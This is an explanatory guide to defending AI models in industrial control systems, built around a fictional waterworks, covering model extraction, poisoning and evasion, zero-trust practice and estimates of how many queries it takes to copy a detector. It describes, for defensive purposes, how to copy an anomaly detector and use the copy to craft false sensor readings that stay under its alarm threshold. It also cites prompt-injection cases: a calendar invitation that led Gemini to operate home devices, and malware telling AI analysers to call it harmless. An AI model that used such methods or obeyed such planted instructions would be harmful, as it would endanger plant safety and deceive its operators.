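# Protecting AI systems in industrial control from model extraction and adversarial attacks with zero-trust architecture

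## Background: AI in industrial control, the attacks and zero trust

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that run an industrial process, such as treating drinking water or processing natural gas. Engineers have used statistical models in these systems for many years. Plant owners now also use machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of hand-written rules, to spot faults, advise operators and, in a few plants, move the valves. An attacker who collects enough of a model's inputs and outputs can build a working copy of it, and one who can alter the data it receives can make it give wrong answers. Network segmentation and zero trust are defences against both attacks. Segmentation divides a plant's network into separately guarded parts, while zero trust grants no access merely because a request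 comes from inside the network.

### Operational technology and its priorities

Industrial control systems are a type of operational technology (OT), the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. OT differs from information technology (IT), which handles business data. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a standard US reference from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts building automation, transport systems and door-access systems as OT. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

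In a system that controls a water tank, a sensor measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer near the equipment, reads the sensor and starts a pump when the level drops too low. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from all the PLCs, displays them on the operators' screens and sends the operators' commands back to the PLCs. Chemical plants and refineries often use a distributed control system (DCS) for the same job. A data historian is a database of time-stamped readings. Engineers consult it after a fault, and it supplies most of the training data for an AI model.

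Office security usually puts confidentiality first, because the typical loss is stolen data. For OT, NIST puts integrity (data and commands are correct) and availability (the system keeps running) ahead of confidentiality, with safety as the overriding concern. This is because a program in a PLC acts directly on pumps, burners and chemical feeds, so a wrong command can wreck equipment, pollute a river or kill someone. The incidents NIST lists include unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds and false information on operators' screens, which an attacker may use to hide a change or provoke operators into a harmful response.

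Isolation used to provide much of OT's protection. Early OT ran on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols and had little connection to other systems. Owners then linked it to business networks, added remote access and bought ordinary computers and operating systems for it. Each change had a good commercial reason, but together they removed much of the separation that the old equipment depended on. AI models add to the traffic because they need data from many devices at once and sometimes run on another company's computers.

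### What AI does at each level of a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts systems into levels by their distance from the physical process, from field devices at Level 0 to enterprise networks at Levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) maps AI uses onto these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued this voluntary guide for owners and operators of critical infrastructure on 3 December 2025, together with the FBI, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

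| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses in CISA's table |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of the data for training models and finding deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
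| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business IT | Language models and AI agents for workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

Predictive models are the main type of AI at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used at Levels 4 and 5 and may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies think language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions.

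The level matters because it largely determines how much time people have to catch a mistake. A bad maintenance forecast at Level 3 may send a technician to a healthy pump, while a bad output at Level 1 or 2 can change the process before anyone has reviewed that output. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Apart from the small models at Level 1, nearly every AI application in their table is for monitoring or advice.

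### Learned controllers in working plants

Some plants let AI control equipment directly instead of only advising operators. The longest-running case with a detailed public account is at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where AI controls a tower that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the tower's level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa built a simulator from plant data and used it to train a controller with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. For six months, the controller only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. It then began adjusting the valves itself.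 In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, and it has since been in routine production for more than four years.

ENEOS reports about 40% less steam use than under manual control. This figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from a talk at Yokogawa's own user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the write-up. The controller's four years of daily use are harder to exaggerate. Fixed rules limit its outputs, the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic safety cut-outs) stay active, and operators can switch it off and return to conventional control.

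A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated learned controllers now directly run acid gas removal there. The company reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas. A detailed evaluation is still under way.

The closest case to a municipal waterworks is in Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people in Alberta, Canada. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes how software from the start-up RL Core continually adjusts the chemical dose and how often the filters are washed. Plant operators set the limits for these adjustments, and the software runs on servers at the site. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* presents the project as a pilot whose results point to possible savings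 of 13% in chemicals and 15% in the water lost to filter cleaning. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more than two years of sensor logs from the same site. The program in that paper only predicts sensor values and does not control the plant, so the results are not evidence of how well the controller performs.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports a less successful trial, comparing a learned controller with a rule-based one in an industrial energy system. In a 90-day simulation, the learned controller cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the real equipment, it cost slightly more than the rule-based controller, 8.6 against 8.3 cents, and was worse at keeping supply secure. The real test lasted only three days, so the cost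 difference could easily be noise. The gap between simulation and plant still matters for security, because a controller that needs correction after installation needs people with permission to change it, probably more than once.

### The example plant

The worked examples use a fictional waterworks that treats drinking water for a town. Its control system records 51 signals once a second, which produces 86,400 rows a day, or about 4.4 million values.

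The number 51 comes from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) built for security research. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) logged 51 sensors and actuators there for 11 days and attacked the plant during the last four. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, their paper, counts 36 attacks, while SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41. Another common test set, BATADAL, covers a simulated water distribution network. SUTD's *BATtle of Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL)* page describes a year of normal operation and about six months with attacks, and WaterFutures counts 43 columns of sensor readings in it.

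Fifty-one signals is a fairly small number. The Drayton Valley logs hold 480 channels, also recorded once a second. Coblin and colleagues kept 142 of these as features after discarding sensors with missing or constant values. Estimates for the example plant may therefore need adjusting for a larger site.

The plant has three AI systems:

- An anomaly detector at Level 3. It has learned the normal behaviour of the process from the historian, and it gives each new stretch of readings a score for how far they depart from normal. Above a set threshold, operators get an alarm.
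- A learned pump controller at Level 2. It reads tank levels and flows and sends pump settings to the PLCs, which carry them out within limits that the plant's engineers have fixed. As at Yokkaichi, nobody approves each setting.
- A maintenance model that a vendor hosts outside the plant. The plant sends extracts from the historian, and the vendor's service returns a list of pumps that probably need attention.

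These three systems differ in what an outsider could see. The detector's output stays on a few screens and servers inside the site. Anyone with access to flow or power readings can follow the pump controller's decisions through the pumps' behaviour. Another company holds the maintenance model, its inputs and its outputs, and the plant owner does not control that company's staff or systems.

### Poisoning, evasion and extraction

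*Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 studies and sorts the attacks on industrial AI into three types.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data used to train or retrain a model so that it learns something wrong. The damage can be general, as when accuracy drops everywhere, or it can lie dormant until a particular condition occurs. Models lose accuracy as processes change, a problem engineers call drift and usually correct by retraining on fresh data. Suppose the example plant retrains its anomaly detector every month on recent historian data. An attacker who raises one level reading slightly each day could get the false level into the training set through this routine retraining.

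An evasion attack happens once the model is in use. The attacker alters the data the model receives, without changing the model itself, so that it gives a wrong answer. Plain sensor falsification, by contrast, needs no AI. In one of the SWaT experiments, Goh and colleagues replaced a tank's level reading with a false high value. The PLC therefore kept a pump running while the real water level fell below its low mark, which can damage the pump if it continues. An anomaly detector is meant to catch such falsification, for example by checking whether the reported level fits the measured flows. In an evasion attack, the attacker chooses false readings that also keep the detector's score below its alarm threshold.

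Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its inputs and outputs, without access to its stored parameters. The attacker sends the model many inputs, or simply records those it receives anyway, notes the answers and trains a new model on the pairs. Researchers often measure success by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original. For an original model *f*, a copy *g* and test inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

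fidelity = (number of inputs *x*ᵢ for which *g*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ)) / *n*

A copy can have high fidelity and still be of little use to an attacker. Suppose the detector in the example plant classifies each second as "normal" or "alarm", and labels 432 of a day's 86,400 seconds "alarm". A copy that always answers "normal" has a fidelity of 99.5% on that day's data, but it is useless to an attacker who wants to know where the alarms begin. Any fidelity figure should therefore be reported with the inputs used to measure it.

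Extraction is theft of intellectual property, and it can also help an attacker prepare an evasion attack. Kim and colleagues note that it can make more advanced attacks easier later on. An attacker who experiments on the live detector risks an alarm with each failed attempt, and after a few alarms somebody will inspect the tank. With a copy of the detector on their own computer, called a surrogate model, the attacker can test millions of altered readings without alerting the plant, then send it only those the copy classifies as normal. This works to the extent that the original classifies the chosen readings the same way, which agreement on ordinary readings does not guarantee.

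Model extraction complicates the usual OT ranking, in which confidentiality comes last. An attacker who copies the detector can use the copy to rehearse an attack on integrity, which ranks near the top. The copying itself stops no pumps and changes no readings, so an owner who considers only the immediate effects might reasonably treat it as a minor commercial problem.

A surrogate is of little use unless the attacker can change sensor readings, and even then a faithful copy may be unnecessary, because a substitute trained on public data from a similar plant might be enough. Extraction mainly reduces the effort an attack takes and the risk of discovery. The size of this benefit depends on the model and on who can reach it, which is a good reason to estimate each system's exposure before spending money on defences.

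### Zero trust in a plant

Traditional network defence puts a strong barrier around the network and largely trusts whatever is inside. Zero trust checks each request by identity, context and risk, and grants no access on the basis of network location. It also assumes that an intruder is already inside, so much of the work is limiting how far they can get. In the example plant, a maintenance contractor's laptop on the control network might request the anomaly detector's scores. Under the traditional approach, the detector's server would send them because the laptop is on the right network, whereas under zero trust it would send them only if the contractor, on that device, had a current reason to request them.

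The official guide to applying zero trust in plants is CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, published on 29 April 2026 with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. It is for zero-trust specialists who may know little about plants, and for the owners and operators who have to work with them. Its recommendations are meant primarily for the US government, but any organisation with operational technology can apply them.

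Much of the agencies' guidance concerns the problems with applying office security methods to a plant unchanged, which the agencies call "neither reasonable nor feasible". Equipment may stay in service for decades, and many older devices cannot support modern access controls. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. A routine network scan that is harmless in an office may knock an old controller offline. Strict access control can also be dangerous, because an operator locked out during an emergency cannot shut a valve. The agencies therefore treat emergency access as non-negotiable. Where a device cannot check a request itself, they advise putting protection around the device.

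Neither guide fully covers how to protect an AI model in a plant. The 2025 guide on AI mentions adversarial inputs and data poisoning, but its table of AI risks has no entry for copying a model. The 2026 guide on zero trust covers controllers, workstations, credentials and remote access, so an owner has to work out how its advice applies to a model that reads 51 signals and outputs an alarm score or a pump setting. For guidance on extraction, the owner has to rely on published research, much of which measures attacks on test plants and recorded data.

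## List every path by which someone can query, feed, change or copy the model

The plant owner has to know who can reach a model before estimating how exposed it is. In their zero-trust guide, CISA and its partners tell owners to start with an asset inventory, a regularly updated list of systems, hardware and software. In the AI guide, they also ask owners to list every AI component and anything that relies on one.

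### Taking the inventory

Models can be hard to find because some OT devices now come with AI built in. These devices may need an internet connection to use it. CISA advises owners to ask vendors which AI features a product has, where its models run and what software it contains. Vendors can rarely supply the software list for older products.

Network monitoring helps show which systems exchange data. Passive tools only listen to traffic, so they are safe around old controllers. But CISA warns that automated tools may give partial results in heavily segmented networks, so somebody has to compare the results with contracts, firewall rules and purchase records, and talk to the operators.

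For each model, the owner then answers five questions:

- Who can submit inputs?
- Who can see the outputs, including scores, alarms and dashboards?
- Which sensors feed it?
- Who can retrain or update it?
- Where are its parameters, including backups and test copies?

The answers should name accounts, devices and companies, since nobody can check "the operations team" against a firewall rule. The table should also include everyone who could use a path, even if they aren't supposed to, such as an engineer who left last year but whose account still works.

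With a few invented details about staff and suppliers, the inventory for the example plant looks like this:

| Question | Anomaly detector | Pump controller | Maintenance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit inputs? | The historian; anyone who can write to it or alter readings on the way there | The PLCs that report levels and flows; anyone who can alter those reports | The plant's export program; the vendor's other customers, with their own data |
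| Who can see outputs? | Operators, engineers and anyone with access to the server's logs | Anyone who can read pump commands, flow or power use | Maintenance planners and vendor staff |
| Which sensors feed it? | All 51 signals | Tank levels and flows | Pump signals in the historian extracts |
| Who can retrain or update it? | The plant's data engineer, every month | The company that installed it, through a remote connection | The vendor |
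| Where are the parameters? | A Level 3 server, its backups and the data engineer's laptop | A Level 2 server and the installer's test system | The vendor's servers |

Extracting the detector requires its inputs paired with the resulting scores. Someone who can see only the scores can get the inputs through a historian login. The owner should therefore look for accounts that can read both, even if each permission seems harmless on its own.

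### Paths that owners miss

Vendor connections are easy to forget. The company that installed the pump controller may have set up remote access for the first few weeks of operation and never removed it. CISA says attackers have entered plant networks through insecure, unrestricted vendor access. Some products also make external connections that the vendor has not explained. A practical check is to ask each vendor for a list of its connections and compare it with a few months of outgoing traffic, which should be long enough to catch a monthly update.

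An alarm screen can also serve as an unintended query interface. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit research organisation, includes indirect access through a product that uses AI. According to MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service*, logs or metadata may reveal such a model's outputs. In the example plant, a screen that plots the detector's score beside the tank readings shows a viewer an input and its matching output every second. A viewer who can also change a reading, for instance by opening a drain valve, can choose some of the inputs. A screen that shows only "normal" or "alarm" reveals less, but it still shows which side of the threshold each input falls on.

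CISA advises owners to log an AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps, which investigators need after an incident. However, an attacker who obtains these logs could use them to train a copy of the model. MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection* lists models, datasets and the data produced by interacting with a model among the things attackers collect. The logs should therefore have their own row in the inventory, and probably access rules as strict as those for the model file.

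### Five attacker positions

The paths open to an attacker depend on where they start. For the example plant, five positions cover most cases:

| Position | What the attacker can reach | Attacks this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user of the vendor's service | The maintenance model, through a customer account | Extraction of that model; poisoning if the vendor trains on customers' data |
| Intruder in the IT network | Historian extracts, maintenance reports and any model files on office computers | Theft of data and model files; extraction from recorded pairs; evasion or poisoning through altered extracts |
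| Intruder in the OT network | Live readings, pump commands, the historian and the detector's scores | Extraction of the detector or controller; evasion; poisoning through the historian |
| Vendor | The model it supplies, its parameters and its updates | Direct copying; poisoning; changes to the model itself |
| Insider | Whatever the job allows, often in both networks | Potentially all of these, within the person's permissions |

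An outside user may be a genuine customer or someone using a customer's stolen password. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* describes how legitimate access to a model can help an attacker learn about it and test an attack. Systems that rely on the same model share its weaknesses, so an attacker could find a flaw through one waterworks' account and use it against a second plant, though they would still need a way to alter that plant's data.

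An intruder in the IT network can tamper with the maintenance model without touching a controller. If the historian extracts pass through an office server, the intruder can edit them to make a failing pump look healthy before they go to the vendor. The intruder would normally have to cross into the OT network to mislead the detector or the pump controller.

An intruder in the OT network can read most traffic because it is unencrypted, and may be able to alter it. Some attacks on sensor data need no network access. MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* covers attackers who influence a model where its data originates. For example, a contractor could warm a temperature probe by hand.

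A vendor doesn't need to extract its own model, so the greater concern is somebody who breaks into the vendor or impersonates it. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* includes changes to a model's parameters or architecture and malware that runs when a computer loads the model. MITRE's *Model* notes that loading a model often means executing saved code. In one case recorded by MITRE, the security team Unit 42 showed that an attacker could re-register a deleted account name on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and publish a malicious model at the old address. Software that still pointed there could then install the attacker's model. An owner should ask where the vendor gets its models.

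Insiders have legitimate access and know the process. The data engineer in the example plant could copy the detector onto a memory stick or slip false readings into the monthly retraining data. The engineer could also lose the laptop, so the inventory should record the path even if the owner trusts the engineer.

### How much an attacker knows

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about a model. A white-box attacker knows its architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker is in between, and might know the type of model and the sensors it reads, and have some similar data, but lack the parameters.

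Grey-box knowledge is the most realistic assumption for an intruder in a plant, because vendors advertise their methods, engineers publish papers, and operator screens show signal names. MITRE points out that an attacker who knows the model's architecture can build a more realistic substitute. White-box knowledge is realistic for vendors, some insiders and anyone who finds the model file. Encrypting the file on disk does not always protect it. In another ATLAS case, researchers at the security company Skyld recovered AI models from the Google Photos app for Android. Some were unencrypted, and the researchers captured the encrypted ones after the app had decrypted them. An attacker who can take home a plant device with a small built-in model might be able to do something similar.

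Attackers often find it harder to learn about the physical process than about the model. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) points out that two factories making the same product can have very different control systems. Some past attackers spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting. Reconnaissance can also give an attacker away. In 2014 defenders reportedly discovered a version of Havex, malware that can gather information about industrial networks, after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown.

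An attacker who has the historian's records can train their own model of the process and rehearse attacks on it without querying the plant's detector. For this reason, Cary and Cebul put protecting the historian first among their recommendations. The inventory should count read access to the historian as a path to a substitute model, even if the account cannot see the detector's scores.

Seven months may no longer be a good guide to how long this work takes. Kim and colleagues describe an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's model, Claude, to do most of the practical work, including reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities. Industrial processes may be harder for AI to map than office networks, but an owner should not rely on that.

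### Recording the threats with ATLAS and ATT&CK

ATLAS covers the AI side of an attack. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruders' behaviour, has a separate matrix for industrial control systems called ATT&CK for ICS. Both catalogues group attackers' methods (techniques) under the aims they serve (tactics). ATLAS had 16 tactics in its July 2026 release. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives 12 tactics and 78 techniques for ATT&CK for ICS as of October 2026.

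The plant owner has to connect ATLAS to ATT&CK for ICS. Fourteen of the ATLAS tactics cross-reference ATT&CK, but they point to the Enterprise matrix, which mainly covers office and cloud systems. The official guides do not link the two either. CISA's AI guide recommends ATLAS alongside the Enterprise matrix, while the zero-trust guide lists ATT&CK for ICS as a resource but not ATLAS.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a MITRE research centre, offers a reference architecture for combined IT and OT environments as a starting point. It assigns each asset to the Enterprise or ICS part of ATT&CK and identifies nine hybrid assets that need techniques from more than one part. The centre's *Threat Model Methodology* combines techniques from several sources into one list of candidates, some of which will not apply to every asset. The owner of an AI system can add ATLAS as another source.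 The example plant's detector runs on an ordinary server inside the control network, so it needs entries for the server's operating system, the industrial process and the model.

A record of one possible attack on the detector might look like this:

| Step | Where it happens | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Enter through a vendor's remote connection | Plant | ATT&CK for ICS: Initial Access |
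| Collect readings and detector scores | Plant | ATT&CK for ICS: Collection; ATLAS: AI Artifact Collection |
| Train a copy of the detector | Attacker's computer | ATLAS: Extract AI Model |
| Try out false tank readings on the copy | Attacker's computer | ATLAS: Craft Adversarial Data |
| Feed the chosen readings to the plant | Plant | ATT&CK for ICS: Impair Process Control; ATLAS: Evade AI Model |
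| A pump runs dry | Plant | ATT&CK for ICS: Impact |

MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* notes that offline work is hard to detect, so the owner's chances to detect or stop this attack come while the intruder is collecting data and when the false readings arrive.

The ATLAS definition of extraction is a little narrow for a plant. MITRE's ATLAS entry, *Extract AI Model*, describes copying a model by repeated queries, either to avoid paying for each query or to steal intellectual property. This fits the vendor's maintenance service well, but an intruder in the control network may send no queries and may want the copy to rehearse sabotage. It makes sense to use the ATLAS entry for both cases and note how the attacker gets the data.

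The record should also state which release of each catalogue it uses, because an old threat list may contain entries that have since changed and lack newer ones. In May, Cunningham (2026) reported new techniques, mitigations and case studies in ATLAS, and the October release of ATT&CK retired some material on industrial systems.

### What the official guides leave out

Neither official guide names model extraction. The AI guide names adversarial inputs, data poisoning and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a language model reads). Its closest warning to extraction is that process data used for training may stay in a model "(statistically)" for longer than the owner intended. CISA and its partners are concerned that the model might reveal information about the plant's activities.

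Some of the guides' advice would help against extraction anyway. CISA recommends keeping access logs for AI systems and tracking outgoing data by asset and identity, which could reveal an account that collects unusually many answers.

### The record of real attacks

ATLAS case studies 42 to 66, Kim and colleagues' account of the risks and a 2026 overview of industrial incidents contain no confirmed case of someone extracting or misleading an industrial AI system outside research. Seven of the 25 ATLAS cases are real incidents, and the rest are demonstrations by researchers. In the demonstration closest to physical equipment, researchers at the security company SafeBreach hid instructions in a calendar invitation, which led Google's Gemini assistant to operate a home's connected windows, lights and boiler.

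Real attackers have extracted other kinds of AI. MITRE records Anthropic's February 2026 report that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had trained their own models on Claude's answers, using about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. Attackers have also tried at least once to mislead a security AI. In June 2025, Check Point Research found prototype malware with embedded instructions for AI analysis tools to report it as harmless, but these did not work on the models the researchers tested.

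Kim and colleagues write that the risks of AI in security are "no longer theoretical", but their example is the Claude espionage campaign, in which the attackers used AI rather than targeting it. ATT&CK's October 2026 release added campaigns against US water utilities, so it is well established that attackers are interested in waterworks, but not that they are interested in the AI used there.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. Logging in OT is often minimal, according to CISA, and copying a model does not disturb the process. Few plants let AI control equipment, so attackers have also had few such targets.

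Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), a security company's industrial research team, describes the nearest industrial precedent, a campaign against internet-exposed PLCs at critical infrastructure sites in the United States. The attackers stole project files, which can contain some of the process knowledge that is otherwise hard to obtain, and falsified the data sent to operators' screens. Any AI model that took its readings from the same data would also have received false inputs, whether or not the attackers knew it was there.

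## Estimate how many queries it takes to copy a model

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how complicated the model is, how much each answer reveals, and whether the attacker can choose the inputs. The choice of inputs is often the easiest of these for an owner to control. For the anomaly detector in the example plant, reasonable estimates range from 52 queries, which normal traffic produces in less than a minute, to about 300,000.

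### Recovering a model or imitating it

An attacker can try to recover a model's exact parameters or only imitate its behaviour. Exact recovery is realistic for simple models. Neural networks with different parameters can give identical outputs, for instance when two internal units are swapped, so an attacker usually trains a surrogate to produce the same outputs.

How good a copy has to be depends on what the attacker wants it for. A copy can be judged by its accuracy, which is the share of inputs it gets right, or by its fidelity, which is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, including the same mistakes. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, measured both in attacks on three image classifiers. In one test, the copy classified 96.7% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 93.6% for the original. It matched 98% of the original's correct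 answers but only 21% of its mistakes.

The copy's overall fidelity of 93.5% makes it excellent for someone who wants to sell a rival product. But that figure is a poor guide to how useful the copy would be to someone who wants to get false readings past the detector, because that person is looking for attacks the detector misses.

### The simplest case: a linear model

Suppose the example plant's detector multiplies each of its 51 signals by a fixed weight and adds a constant:

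score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₁*x*₅₁ + *b*

The attacker must find 52 unknowns, the 51 weights and the constant *b*. Each query that returns an exact score gives one equation, so 52 queries determine the model if the equations are independent (none follows from the others). For example, a row of zeros has the score *b*. A row with one signal set to 1 and the rest to zero has the score *b* plus that signal's weight, so 51 such rows, one for each signal, give all the weights.

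Many models return a probability *p* instead of a raw score, usually calculated as *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). This gives the owner little protection, because the attacker can reverse the formula: score = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on two-class models. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. They also copied a model they had trained on Amazon's prediction service, using 650 queries that took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. The number of queries did not depend on the size of the training set, so collecting more data would not make a linear detector harder to copy.

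If the detector returns only "alarm" or "no alarm", the attacker has to search for the boundary between the two. The attacker starts with one row that triggers an alarm and one that does not, queries the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the answer changes. Ten queries narrow the position by a factor of 1,024. Two points fix a line in two dimensions and three fix a plane in three dimensions, so 51 points fix the flat boundary of a model with 51 signals. At ten queries each, finding those points takes about 510 queries.

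Ten queries per point is fairly coarse, and small errors in the points can add up to a larger error in the weights. When Tramèr and colleagues tested a boundary search of this kind, it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with exact probabilities. At that ratio, copying the detector would take 2,600 queries. They had more success retraining a copy several times, each time querying the inputs it classified with the least confidence. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of test inputs, which would correspond to about 1,050 queries for the detector.

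### Why neural networks take more queries

A small neural network might pass the 51 signals through a hidden layer of 20 units, each of which combines all the signals differently. It has 51 × 20 weights leading into the layer, 20 leading out and 21 constants, or 1,061 unknowns. The equations are no longer linear, so the attacker cannot solve them directly and has to adjust the copy step by step until its answers match the model's. This process can get stuck at a poor fit. If the model returns only labels, such as "alarm", the attacker also has to trace a boundary that bends, and finding points on it in one region helps little in locating it elsewhere.

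Tramèr and colleagues tested a network of this kind with 2,225 unknowns. When the network returned exact probabilities, two queries per unknown produced a copy that agreed with it on 99.9% of test data. At a more cautious five queries per unknown, copying the example detector would take 5,305 queries. When the network returned only labels, they used 100 queries per unknown, and the copy agreed with it on 99.2% of test data and 98.2% of inputs drawn at random from the full range. At that rate, copying the example detector would take 106,100 queries.

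A detector may also read more than one second of data at a time. If it reads 60 seconds, for example, it has 3,060 inputs and, with the same hidden layer, 61,241 unknowns. At five queries per unknown, the attacker needs about 306,000 queries.

Counting unknowns is a reasonable method for small models, but it breaks down for large ones. Oliynyk and colleagues copied a network with about 21 million parameters to 93.4% fidelity with 45,000 queries, one for every 470 parameters or so, although they saw only labels. They suggest looking at the difficulty of the task instead of the size of the model. Tramèr and colleagues measured the linear models and small networks in this table, and Oliynyk and colleagues measured the image classifiers:

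| Model attacked | What the attacker sees and sends | Queries | Agreement on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class linear models | Exact probabilities; random inputs | 41 | 100% |
| Two-class linear models | Labels; chosen inputs | 827 | Over 99% |
| Small neural networks | Exact probabilities; random inputs | 5,410 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural networks | Labels; random or chosen inputs | 108,200 | 99.2% |
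| Image classifier | Labels; the original's training photographs | 1,000 | 82.5% |
| Image classifier | Labels; the original's training photographs | 45,000 | 93.4% |
| Image classifier | Labels; similar photographs | 45,000 | 89.6% |
| Image classifier | Labels; selected computer-generated images | 10,000 | 78.6% |

Oliynyk and colleagues also reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and tested 180 variations of the attack on each of their three models. They concluded that researchers had overstated how much it helps to know the original's architecture. With only 1,000 queries, a smaller network often made a better copy than one with the same architecture as the original. Attackers without real photographs also needed far fewer queries than earlier work suggested. With 10,000 generated images, the copy was about as accurate as one an earlier group had trained with 20 million queries.

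Researchers had understated the importance of the attacker's data. A copy trained on realistic, varied inputs did much better than one trained on simple generated images. Copies also learn the original's correct answers more easily than its mistakes, so a better model is easier to copy faithfully. A plant owner can't reasonably avoid this risk by using a less accurate detector.

These experiments used photographs in ten classes, and results for sensor readings could be quite different. Most of the copies also started from a network already trained on other photographs. After 1,000 queries, a copy trained from scratch reached only 51% fidelity, compared with 82.5% for a pretrained one. An attacker could similarly pretrain a copy of the plant's detector on public data such as SWaT, but differences between plants would probably reduce the benefit.

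An owner should not treat any published query count as the minimum an attacker needs. If an attack succeeded with 5,000 queries, 1,000 might also have been enough. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, note that existing theory cannot predict how hard a model is to copy under given conditions.

### What a copy is worth to an attacker

A copy of the model reveals some information about the process. The weights of a linear model show which signals the detector relies on and which it nearly ignores. Without the copy, an outsider could take months to work this out.

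The copy may also reveal some of the training data. Amazon's service divided numeric inputs into bands that each held the same number of training examples. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the edges of these bands, which revealed part of the data's distribution. If the vendor's maintenance model used similar bands, an attacker could learn something about its other customers' pumps. Some models store training examples directly, and the researchers recovered recognisable versions of the 20 handwritten digits stored in one such model.

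Copying a model first can also reduce the number of queries needed to reconstruct its training data. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach to reconstruct the faces of 40 people from a face-recognition model with about 41,000 queries, whereas querying the model directly would have taken about 800,000. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) also describes data recovery as one of the attacks that extraction makes possible. Differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model reveals about any single training record, may reduce this leakage, but it does not generally stop someone from copying the model.

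The evidence is mixed on how well an attacker can use a copy to prepare an evasion attack. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment by Papernot and colleagues in which copies that agreed with the original on only about 80% of inputs were good enough to produce inputs that often fooled it. When Oliynyk and colleagues tried something similar with very small changes to photographs, between 0% and 16% of the altered images fooled the original. They suspect that the changes were too small. The owner therefore needs to test the detector itself.

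### The copying of language models in 2026

The largest known extraction campaigns have targeted commercial language models. The operators used distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic objects to competitors secretly distilling Claude.

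Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges in February, but the activity reported later was much larger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity up to August. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the company attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, who used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

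Two days before that report came out, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names Alibaba and five other companies. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, posted a summary for its members.

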